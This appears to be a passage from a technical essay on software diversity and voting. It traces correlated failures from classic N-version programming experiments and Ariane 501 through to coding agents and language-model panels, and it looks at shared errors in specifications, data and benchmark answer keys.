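Estimating θ(x) directly requires many programs written to the same specification, which programming competitions supply. An early measurement used more than six thousand programs for one fairly simple problem. The researchers recorded the inputs on which each program failed and combined the records into an approximate difficulty function. Several different programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. Nevertheless, the difficulty function was fairly flat, and a pair of programs would have done almost as well as if their failures were independent.

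This agrees with the model, in which versions fail independently exactly when the difficulty function is flat. It also shows that Eckhardt and Lee were right to treat the size of the variance as something to measure. The model guarantees a shortfall whenever difficulty varies, but it may be negligible.

Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, studied a wider range of problems. His programs came from the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically marks submitted solutions. He ran the programs for about sixty problems, in most cases on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs each. He used only each author's first attempt, because later attempts by the same person tend to have similar faults.

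Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, using a pair instead of one reduced undetected failures by a factor of about a hundred on average. If failures were independent, this gain would keep growing as the programs became more reliable. For example, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together 100,000 times less often than either alone.

One likely explanation is that bad programs contain many different mistakes that spread failures over many inputs, while the mistakes left in good programs mostly affect a few hard inputs. As programs improve, the average of θ then falls faster than its variation from input to input. If this is right, the independence assumption is most misleading for the most reliable programs, which are the ones engineers want for critical systems.

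In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) used the same collection to test one kind of forced diversity, pairing programs written in different languages. They analysed 89,402 programs written to sixty specifications and found a real but small benefit. Van der Meulen compared C, C++ and Pascal in his thesis. These languages are fairly similar, and a programmer who misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it in all three. All of the programs were small, and the programmers had chosen to take part, so the figures may not carry over to professional work on large systems.

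### How far the premises hold

Eckhardt and Lee treat the versions as a random sample from all the programs that teams might write, though they acknowledge that few real projects choose their teams this way. This assumption favors N-version programming because it makes versions fail independently on each particular input. If the teams influence one another, for instance through corrections that a manager sends to all of them, even this limited independence may not hold. Littlewood and colleagues note that advocates of diversity might regard such independence as an unattainable ideal. In the model, even versions that meet this ideal don't fail independently overall.

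The model also assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed population. Real inputs often come in runs, like the hard ones that followed a broken sensor in the NASA experiment. Littlewood and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating a whole sequence of readings as one input. A change in how people use the system is a bigger problem, because it changes both the average and the variance of θ even if the programs stay the same.

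The most important limitation is that the formulas give averages over all the versions a process might produce, while a user has particular versions. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. The system receives the first input 99% of the time, and no program fails on it.

| Program | Chance that a team writes it | Inputs on which it fails (share of all inputs) |
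|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Second (0.1%) and fourth (0.45%) |
| 2 | 20% | Third (0.4%) and fourth (0.45%) |
| 3 | 40% | Third (0.4%) and fourth (0.45%) |
| 4 | 30% | Fifth (0.05%) |

On average, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% that independence predicts. But programs 1 and 4 never fail together, so a user who runs that pair is much better off than the average suggests. Programs 2 and 3 always fail together, so a user gains nothing by adding one to the other. In the 1986 experiment, likewise, some systems of three voting versions were less reliable than some single versions.

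A good average is therefore a reason to adopt a method, but it does not show that the particular versions the method produced are reliable. One pair of versions that never fail together also does not refute the model, just as two heads in a row do not prove that a coin is biased.

### Hard research questions

When AI agents rederive research results, θ(x) is the proportion of derivations from one process (one combination of model, prompt and tools) that give a wrong answer to question x. If the agents don't see one another's work, their errors on a single question may well be independent in the sense of the probability model. Three matching answers are still weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody knows θ for that question. If one agent is wrong because the question is hard, the others face the same difficulty.

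The mix of questions matters too, and open research questions are not a random selection, because people have usually settled the easy ones. Suppose that someone tries each question once in the collection where 90% of questions have θ = 0.01 and 10% have θ = 0.8, then removes every question answered correctly. About 90% of the remaining questions are hard. A new attempt by the same process is wrong on 72% of them, compared with 8.9% of the original collection. If each question has only two possible answers, a majority of three is wrong on 81% of the remaining questions. Voting therefore clearly raises the error rate on these questions, though it would barely have raised it on the original collection.

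This calculation exaggerates the danger in some cases because it assumes that the people who tried the questions before and the agents who try them now find the same things hard. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, method A's earlier failures are evidence that a question is hard for method B only to the extent that θA and θB vary together. A question may also be open because nobody has had the data, time or interest to answer it, in which case it may be easy. But if many capable people have tried a question and failed, it is reasonable to suspect that θ is high for anyone who reasons as they did, including a model that learned from their writing.

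Software researchers could rarely measure θ because programs were expensive. Littlewood observed that a real project can run its versions on a great many inputs but has only two or three versions. With AI agents, versions are cheap, but answer keys are scarce. If the answers are known, two separate derivations of each question are enough to estimate the average effect, Var(θ). The share of single derivations that are wrong estimates E[θ], the share of questions on which both are wrong estimates E[θ²], and Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². If the two derivations come from different models, the same method estimates the covariance between the models' θ values.

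None of this is possible when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 16 of 20 derivations return the first and 4 the second. If the first is right, the estimate of θ is 0.2, and a larger vote will almost certainly succeed. If the second is right, the estimate is 0.8, and a larger vote will almost certainly fail. Another thousand derivations would measure the split more precisely, but they would not show whether θ is above or below one half.

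## What voting still gains when failures are correlated

Versions that fail together more often than they would by chance can still be worth combining. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson report that in their own experiment, a single version failed on an average of 0.0007 of the inputs, and a system of three voting versions on 0.00004. In the NASA experiment with twenty versions, the average rates were 0.006 and 0.0002. Voting therefore removed about 94% of failures in the first experiment and 97% in the second.

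The three-version systems built from the 1986 programs failed roughly 25 times as often as they would have if the versions had failed independently. If three independent versions each fail at the average rate p, the majority failure rate is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0000015 for these programs. For the NASA versions, the same formula gives about 0.0001, half the observed rate. This gap seems oddly small, because the researchers had rejected independence for those versions.

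The NASA average combines very different situations. The program reads sensors that may break, and *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) separates the results by sensor state. The last column of the table below shows how much voting would reduce failures if the versions were independent and equally reliable.

| Sensors already broken | Another one breaks | Failures per million inputs, one version | Failures per million inputs, three voting | Actual reduction | Reduction if independent |
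|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73 | 17 | 4 times | 4,600 times |
| None | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times | 700 times |
| One | No | 38 | 18 | 2 times | 8,800 times |
| One | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times | 52 times |
| Two | No | 83 | 17 | 5 times | 4,000 times |
| Two | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times | 12 times |

Voting improved reliability as much as independence predicts in the two states where versions often failed. In the other four, it improved reliability by a factor of two to five, whereas independence predicts a factor of hundreds or thousands. Van der Meulen found the same pattern in programs written for competitions.

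Much of the average gain from voting comes from protection against one bad version. When only one of three versions fails on an input, the other two always outvote it, however often this happens. In the NASA experiment, according to Cai and colleagues, a single fault in one version (a variable with the wrong starting value) caused more than half of all failures. In the 1986 experiment, the worst version also produced about half of all failures. When Littlewood, Popov and Strigini left it out, the average for single versions fell from 698 failures per million inputs to 354, but the average for systems of three only fell from 37 to 32, because the other versions had already been outvoting it. Without the worst version, voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of 11, down from 19.

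Sometimes nearly every failure affects only one version. In 2002, 34 student teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong programmed the NASA task again from a corrected specification, and Cai and colleagues ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but they failed together on only 57 inputs, never more than two at a time. If their failures were independent, their failure rates would predict about 63 coincident failures, so the total shows no sign of correlation, although one pair failed together three times as often as expected.

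Cai and colleagues conclude that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. This is too high, because they spread the 57 coincident failures over the 5,984 possible three-version systems as if each failure affected only one system. A failure shared by two versions affects all 32 systems that contain both. A correct count gives an average of 139 failures for one version and 0.3 for a three-version system, which makes the system about 456 times as reliable.

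### Three ordinary versions or one good one

The money for three versions could instead go into making a single version better. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Les Hatton argued in 1997 for the three versions, while accepting that their failures are correlated. He compared the gain in reliability from replacing an ordinary program with a "state-of-the-art" one with the gain from having three ordinary programs vote. If, for example, the best developers produce software five times as reliable as usual and voting makes ordinary software 19 times as reliable, the three voting versions are more reliable than the single better one.

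Hatton also claimed that the advantage of voting grows as the required reliability rises, which means voting must help good versions more than mediocre ones. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the 1986 programs by removing versions one at a time, starting with the worst, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after the four worst were removed, then rose to 59 after ten were removed. The last figure supports Hatton, but it depends on very few failures, because a system of three versions was by then failing about once in a million inputs. The NASA data are evidence against the claim, since voting gained least in the states where the versions were most reliable.

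Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They cite a simulation in which removing faults made the remaining failures more dependent. Their modeling allows either trend, and they conclude that nobody can tell in advance which one a project will follow. Hatton's comparison may well hold for a particular project, but it isn't a general rule.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, objects to N-version programming on grounds of cost, arguing that it improves reliability, but too little to compete with other kinds of fault tolerance. It cites a 2001 article in which Lui Sha asked whether a team with limited time and money should write one reliable program or three to vote among, and almost always favored the single program. There was little direct evidence on either side. According to Knight and Leveson, only one of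 the university experiments, by Shimeall and Leveson, had tried to find out whether an alternative would achieve more with the same resources.

### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, which strengthens the case for voting if the versions still differ enough. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 launch interceptor specification to coding agents. Each agent consisted of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run code and correct its own work. The researchers used 23 models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Like the students, the agents received fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers,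 but no advice on algorithms.

As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 of the 69 did. In 12 of the other 21 cases the agent failed to deliver the required program, in five the program crashed immediately, and in four it gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a new reference program, which they had checked with 82 separate tests.

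Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs from 1986. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the student programs failed at least once, but the number is 21.) The 48 programs failed an average of 387 times each, compared with about 700 for the student programs. One of the 48 failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independence predicts about 115. The test statistic z is 29.2, far beyond the threshold for rejecting independence. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences, 3.7, is misleadingly low compared with the tenfold excess of 1986, because the worst program failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected. The thirteen Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, whereas independence predicts fewer than three.

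There were also 419 among the Python programs and 419 among the Rust programs. Changing the language therefore did little to reduce the overlap in failures, and changing the harness did not do much more. Ron and colleagues looked at 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of them, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require a program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program should find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5 because they are almost in a straight line. If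 the permitted radius is 2, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

Another pair of conditions exposed an ambiguity in the specification. The programs must check whether an angle differs from 180° by more than a given amount, but the specification does not settle whether to measure the angle on the inside or the long way round. The choice would make no difference with exact arithmetic, but the comparison function's tolerance depends on the size of the numbers, so comparing 179° with one threshold and 181° with another can give different results when the angle is very close to its threshold. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle one way and the reference program the other, and the researchers counted the resulting disagreements as failures.

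Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits the angle problem but not the circle problem, where the specification is clear and the agents answered a different question. A clearer specification would probably have helped more with the angle problem than with the circle problem.

### How the vote reduced failures

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

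Their published totals reveal where the improvement came from. Suppose that 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs, that two others share ten further inputs, and that every other failure is private. This gives 419 + 10 = 429 coincident failures, as observed. A group of three fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 ways to add one program from outside, plus 816 ways to choose all three from the 18:

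153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 groups

Another 46 groups contain the two programs that share ten inputs. The mean number of failures per group is therefore

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99

and the number of groups that never fail is 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844. Both results match the published figures exactly. The pattern is an inference from totals, and Shape of Code counts slightly more coincident failures within each language (424 to 426), so the details may differ a little.

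On this reading, about 230 of the 387 failures of an average program were private, and 209 of those came from the worst program. Voting removed all the private failures. The fault that 18 programs shared accounted for the other 157, and voting only reduced these to 131.

Voting reduced the shared failures so little because a large minority of the programs made the mistake. On the 419 inputs, the difficulty function θ is about 18/48, or 0.375. A majority vote of three programs then fails about 31% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a single program. Because θ is below one half, larger groups fail less often, but the improvement is slow, and groups of five would still average about 111 failures. A vote among all 48 programs would not have failed at all, but it would have failed on all 419 inputs if 30 of the programs had made the mistake.

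The measured gain from voting also depends on the baseline. A program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, and a random group of three had a 68% chance. But none of the eleven programs written with Codex ever failed, so using any one of them worked as well as the best group and meant running one program instead of three.

The acceptance tests could not have reliably identified those programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst program had a 12% chance. Ten thousand tests would have about a 98% chance of exposing the shared fault, but only if the correct outputs are known.

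This was one small problem, which the agents attempted once in each configuration. The gain was smaller on a wider range of tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given.

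### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The programs in the 2026 experiment had all passed the same test, and most were very good. A test of legal knowledge shows the effect of voting among models of very unequal quality. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen language models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer out of four. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the worst scored 0.577. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843, lower than the best model alone.

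Majority voting can help even when models fail together, although Manrique and colleagues conclude from such failures that it does not. When several models in their study got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Yet the fifteen models scored about 0.75 on average, and the vote scored almost ten percentage points higher, beating eleven of them and losing to four. The vote would therefore be very useful to someone who doesn't know which models are best, though anyone who does know would do better to use those.

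At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of them (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure therefore gives almost no information about what the models know, although Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the models collectively know the answers and that correlated errors prevent the vote from recovering them.

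Leaving weak models out of a vote makes the panel better, but the panel then has to outperform stronger individual models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with small language models that judged whether answers were correct. Its best panel of three, drawn from the five most accurate judges, scored 89.61%, which was 0.06 percentage points better than the best judge alone, and took three times as much computation.

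### When a vote is worth its cost

Voting is most useful to someone who cannot tell good versions from bad ones. It protects against a single bad version without requiring anyone to identify it, and this protection accounts for much or most of the average gain in the 1986 and 2026 experiments. Someone with a trusted answer key can often do as well by testing the versions and keeping the best one. The test questions have to resemble the real work, though, because the model that does best on multiple-choice questions may not do best on harder ones.

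Running three programs on an aircraft means maintaining all of them for decades, so it may be cheaper to run one and spend more on testing it. A research question needs to be answered only once, so a few extra derivations by AI agents require little more than the computation and someone's time to compare the answers.

Voting may reduce failures and still not make a system reliable enough to depend on. Knight and Leveson explain that, for critical aircraft systems, engineers take the official standard to mean no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight. A nineteenfold reduction in failures is valuable in most software, but it falls far short of that standard if a single version fails several hundred times in a million inputs.

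Adding programs to the vote is rarely the best use of further money. In the 2026 experiment, going from one program to three removed all the private failures. Going from three to five would cost two-thirds more and remove only about 15% of the remaining failures, whereas correcting the circle calculation would remove nearly all of them.

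## Errors in the shared problem statement, data and answer key

Separate versions may fail together because an input is hard or because their programmers all received the same wrong information. A common-mode error is one that reaches several versions from a shared source, such as the specification or the data. If a specification gives the wrong value for a physical constant, even careful programmers will use it, whatever languages and algorithms they choose.

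Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, added this difference to the probability model. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two teams fail independently on any particular input x. Salako and Strigini add common influences, which are uncertain events that affect both teams, such as an error in the specification or the choice of test cases. The probability of joint failure on x then becomes

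P(both fail on x) = θA(x)θB(x) + Cov(θA(x), θB(x))

The input is fixed here, and the covariance is taken over the ways the common influences might turn out.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong about x. If it is, every version fails on x; otherwise, each version fails independently with probability 1%. A single version then fails on x with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The table compares x with an input that has the same failure rate only because it is hard.

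| | Hard input, correct specification | Specification that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Two versions both fail | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Majority of three fails | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority of very many fails | 0% | 10.0% |

Voting removes the programmers' own errors, but no number of versions brings the failure rate below 10%.

The distinction is less sharp once the specification exists. If the specification is wrong about x, every version fails on x, so x looks like an extremely hard input. But the remedy is to correct the specification, because better programmers would not help.

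### The specification

Bishop describes an experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, in which three versions of a reactor shutdown program had 104 faults between them. Of these, 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, including 10 from the specification. Testing removed about 91% of the other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults, perhaps because the testers relied on the same document as the programmers.

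In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland programmed a similar system. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault that emerged came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. But five of these faults affected only one program each, because the teams had interpreted the specification differently, and two affected two programs each.

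An unclear specification can therefore be less dangerous than a clear but wrong one. Programmers may resolve an ambiguity in different ways, as coding agents did with the angles in the launch interceptor problem, and their disagreement draws attention to the ambiguity. If the specification clearly requires the wrong thing, competent teams will all implement the same error, and comparing their versions will not reveal it.

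A research prompt can have the same flaw. Suppose twenty agents are asked whether a reform reduced unemployment, and the prompt defines the unemployed as people who receive unemployment benefit. If the reform made benefit harder to get, the number of recipients may fall even though nobody has found work. All twenty agents could do the statistics correctly and still wrongly conclude that the reform reduced unemployment.

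### Ariane 501

The European Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with one active and the other ready to take over. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software, so the design had redundancy without N-version programming.

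The software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had stayed within this limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion failed. The routine was only useful before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that no longer applied.

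The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over. But the standby unit had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the on-board computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

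The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units. The Board gives this as the main reason nobody tested the units on that trajectory. The omission therefore weakened the tests as well as the program. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers used software substitutes for the real units.

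Two separately written programs might have saved the rocket, because the engineers had protected only four of the seven variables they had identified as possible causes of this kind of error, and a second team might have protected the one that failed. But neither team would have had the trajectory, and both would have been required to run the unnecessary routine and shut down after an error.

### Reference works, libraries and input data

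Programmers also share textbooks, compilers and code libraries. In the 1986 experiment, all 27 students had to use the same function to compare real numbers, so a mistake in that function could have affected every version. AI agents may likewise start from a shared project codebase. If a script in it discards every record with a missing value, they will all analyse the same incomplete sample.

Avoiding shared tools isn't always wise. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* that compiler writers can afford high standards because many users share the cost. A team that writes its own replacement may introduce more faults than it avoids.

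Agents that search the same literature can also pick up the same mistake. The six errors in thirteen sets of logarithm tables could have misled anyone who used the tables, however carefully they calculated.

Even a correct program can produce wrong results if its input data are wrong. Ariane 5 had two on-board computers, but once both inertial units stopped, neither could get valid guidance data. A differently written flight program would have had the same problem. Designers of industrial protection systems can reduce this risk by having, for example, one program monitor temperature and the other monitor pressure. If several agents or teams analyse the same dataset, as in the many-analysts studies discussed later, their agreement is not evidence that the data are correct.

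### Test cases

Teams often test all their versions on the same cases. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to show that this makes the versions more alike, because faults that the shared cases miss can survive in all of them.

Suppose each of two versions has a 20% chance of failing on input x, and half of the test suites the testers might create would expose the fault responsible. In the model, testers recognise every failure and programmers then correct the fault completely.

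| Testing | One version fails on x | Both fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| A separate suite for each version | 10% | 1% |
| One suite for both versions | 10% | 2% |
| Two suites, both run on both versions | 5% | 1% |

A single shared suite has a 50% chance of missing the fault, in which case both versions fail with probability 4%, so the overall probability of joint failure is 2%. This is double the probability with separate suites, even though each version is equally reliable in both cases. In general, sharing a suite increases the probability that both versions fail on x by the variance, across possible suites, of a tested version's chance of failing on x.

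But shared testing is still better than none. Popov and Littlewood also note that if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it may be best to run all of them on both versions, as in the last row.

In back-to-back testing, testers compare the versions' outputs and investigate any difference. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 faults when researchers repeated PODS. Popov and Littlewood consider the worst case, in which coincident failures are always identical, so the comparison misses them. In that case, back-to-back testing improves each version without making the pair any more reliable, and after enough testing the versions fail on exactly the same inputs. Something similar can happen in rederivation if researchers stop once they have resolved every disagreement between agents, because the remaining errors are the ones the agents share.

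Tests can also be wrong. The PODS comparison revealed a fault shared by programs that had seemed perfect, and Bishop traces it to an incorrect acceptance test. A research prompt might similarly require agents to check their code by reproducing a published estimate. If the estimate is wrong, they may alter correct code until it gives the wrong number.

### The answer key

Answer keys contain errors too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and reviewed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

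The corrected edition followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors were about eight times as common as the second reviews had suggested, unless the later review used a much stricter standard.

Coding benchmarks use tests as their answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public software projects. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The blog Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found material problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. This is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The full set could contain more flawed tasks,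 because the audit did not cover the other 362.

SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes some tasks as too strict and others as vague or misleading, and reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement of the benchmark.

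A wrong key can make independent models look correlated. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of 1,000 questions, independently, and that the key is wrong on 50 questions. Suppose also that neither model ever gives the key's wrong answer. Both then count as wrong on all 50. On the other 950, each fails 95 times and they fail together about 9.5 times. The measured rates are:

- each model fails: (95 + 50) / 1,000 = 14.5%
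- both fail: (9.5 + 50) / 1,000 = 5.95%
- both would fail if independent: 0.145² = 2.1%

The models appear to fail together 2.8 times as often as chance predicts, although they are independent. If each model's true failure rate is 1%, the same 50 errors in the key make them appear to fail together 14 times as often as chance predicts. A faulty key exaggerates error correlation more when the models are better. It also makes them appear to share misconceptions, because their matching correct answers both count as wrong.

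The opposite happens if the key contains the same mistakes as the models' answers, because shared failures then count as successes. This could easily happen if a language model wrote the key. Auditing only the answers marked wrong will not reveal these errors.

### Duplicating what the versions share

Writing more than one specification can help guard against a wrong one. C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independent specifications and checked them against each other. If one author misunderstands the problem and the other does not, the comparison can reveal the mistake before anyone writes a program. In a 1983 experiment, Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications for 18 programs, but one person wrote all three. Different notations may lead programmers to think about a problem differently, but they offer little protection if the specifications' author has misunderstood it.

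Littlewood and Strigini explain that even diverse specifications must start from a common statement of what the system has to do, so an error in that statement can still reach every version. Someone also has to check that the specifications are equivalent and keep them equivalent whenever one changes, or correct programs may disagree. Several experiments have used different specification languages, but Littlewood and Strigini found no clear evidence that this improves reliability much beyond what separate development achieves.

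Salako and Strigini prove a more general result. If two teams work in statistically identical ways, replacing something they share with two independent equivalents never makes the pair less reliable on average, provided nothing else changes. Complete separation can do harm, however, because it stops a team that finds an error in the specification from telling the others. Telling them removes a likely cause of shared faults, though a bad correction could introduce a new one. According to Salako and Strigini, the decision not to use diverse application software in the Boeing 777 was based on the argument that isolating the teams would impede communication.

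For research, two people could write the question separately, working only from a short description of what they want to know. In the unemployment example, one might count people who receive benefit, while the other counts people who are looking for work. If the agents' answers differ, that may expose the faulty definition. The additional derivations take little effort, but someone has to work out whether one of the questions is wrong or the two ask about different things.

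Collecting the data separately also protects against errors in the data, but it usually takes far longer. Another derivation may take an agent minutes, whereas a new survey or laboratory experiment can take months. Even separate surveys may share a source of error. If two surveys draw their samples from the same list of addresses, both will miss anyone who is not on it.

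## How far language models share errors, and which differences reduce it

Agents given a correct question and sound data may still make the same mistakes if their language models are alike. Companies develop their models separately but train them on much of the same public text. Separate development did not make programmers' errors independent, so its effect on models' errors is worth measuring.

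### Measures of shared error

One measure of shared error is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. If a question has k options, two models that pick wrong options at random will match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is one third for four options.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

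Random choice is a low baseline, because multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option that would attract a careless person too. The measure also does not reflect how often two models are wrong on the same question. Two models that are both wrong on ten questions in 10,000 will score 100% if they choose the same wrong answer to each of those ten.

Error correlation captures what this measure leaves out. Let p₁ and p₂ be the proportions of questions that two models get wrong, and p₁₂ the proportion that both get wrong. The correlation is

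ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ between two models' failures is zero if they fail independently and one if they fail on exactly the same questions. For example, if each model gets 20% of questions wrong and both fail on the same 12% of questions, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. Like a count of coincident failures, ρ does not measure whether the wrong answers match.

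A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes. Suppose that the errors of N models each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the models were independent, it would be σ²/N. The effective number is the number of independent models whose average would vary as much:

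N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, three models count as 1.5 independent ones, and no number of models can count as more than two.

The formula describes the variance of an average, not how often a majority vote will be right. In the earlier example, where versions fail on 1% of easy inputs and 40% of hard ones, the error correlation is about 0.29, so any number of versions would count as at most 3.4 independent ones. But a majority vote among enough of them would almost always be right.

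### Panels that count as one or two votes

Many of the available measurements of shared errors come from judges, models that grade or classify text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

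The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. According to Kohli, independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the errors may be disputes about ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

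Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly. Fifteen models with freely available weights answered 529 questions about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten so that overestimates and underestimates could cancel when they averaged the answers.

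Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty such answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and thirty were equivalent to 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by about three-quarters.

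Repeated answers from the same model to the same question varied independently, as Eckhardt and Lee assumed for separate programming teams. But each model had a typical error on each question, and further answers only gave a more precise estimate of that error.

The models' errors were similar partly because all fifteen tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. But this tendency accounted for only about 17% of the variation in typical error between questions, and the models' errors remained similar after the researchers removed its effect. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either, since leaving out the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged made little difference.

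### Forecasts and the luck they share

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported an even higher correlation between models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast and correlated the results. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Three models then count as

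3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Spiro gives an effective number of about 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models.

This correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because all their errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which is partly luck. Suppose two people forecast fair coin tosses, and each separately picks a random probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 for every toss. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.99, because both forecasts are about 0.5 too low whenever the coin lands heads.

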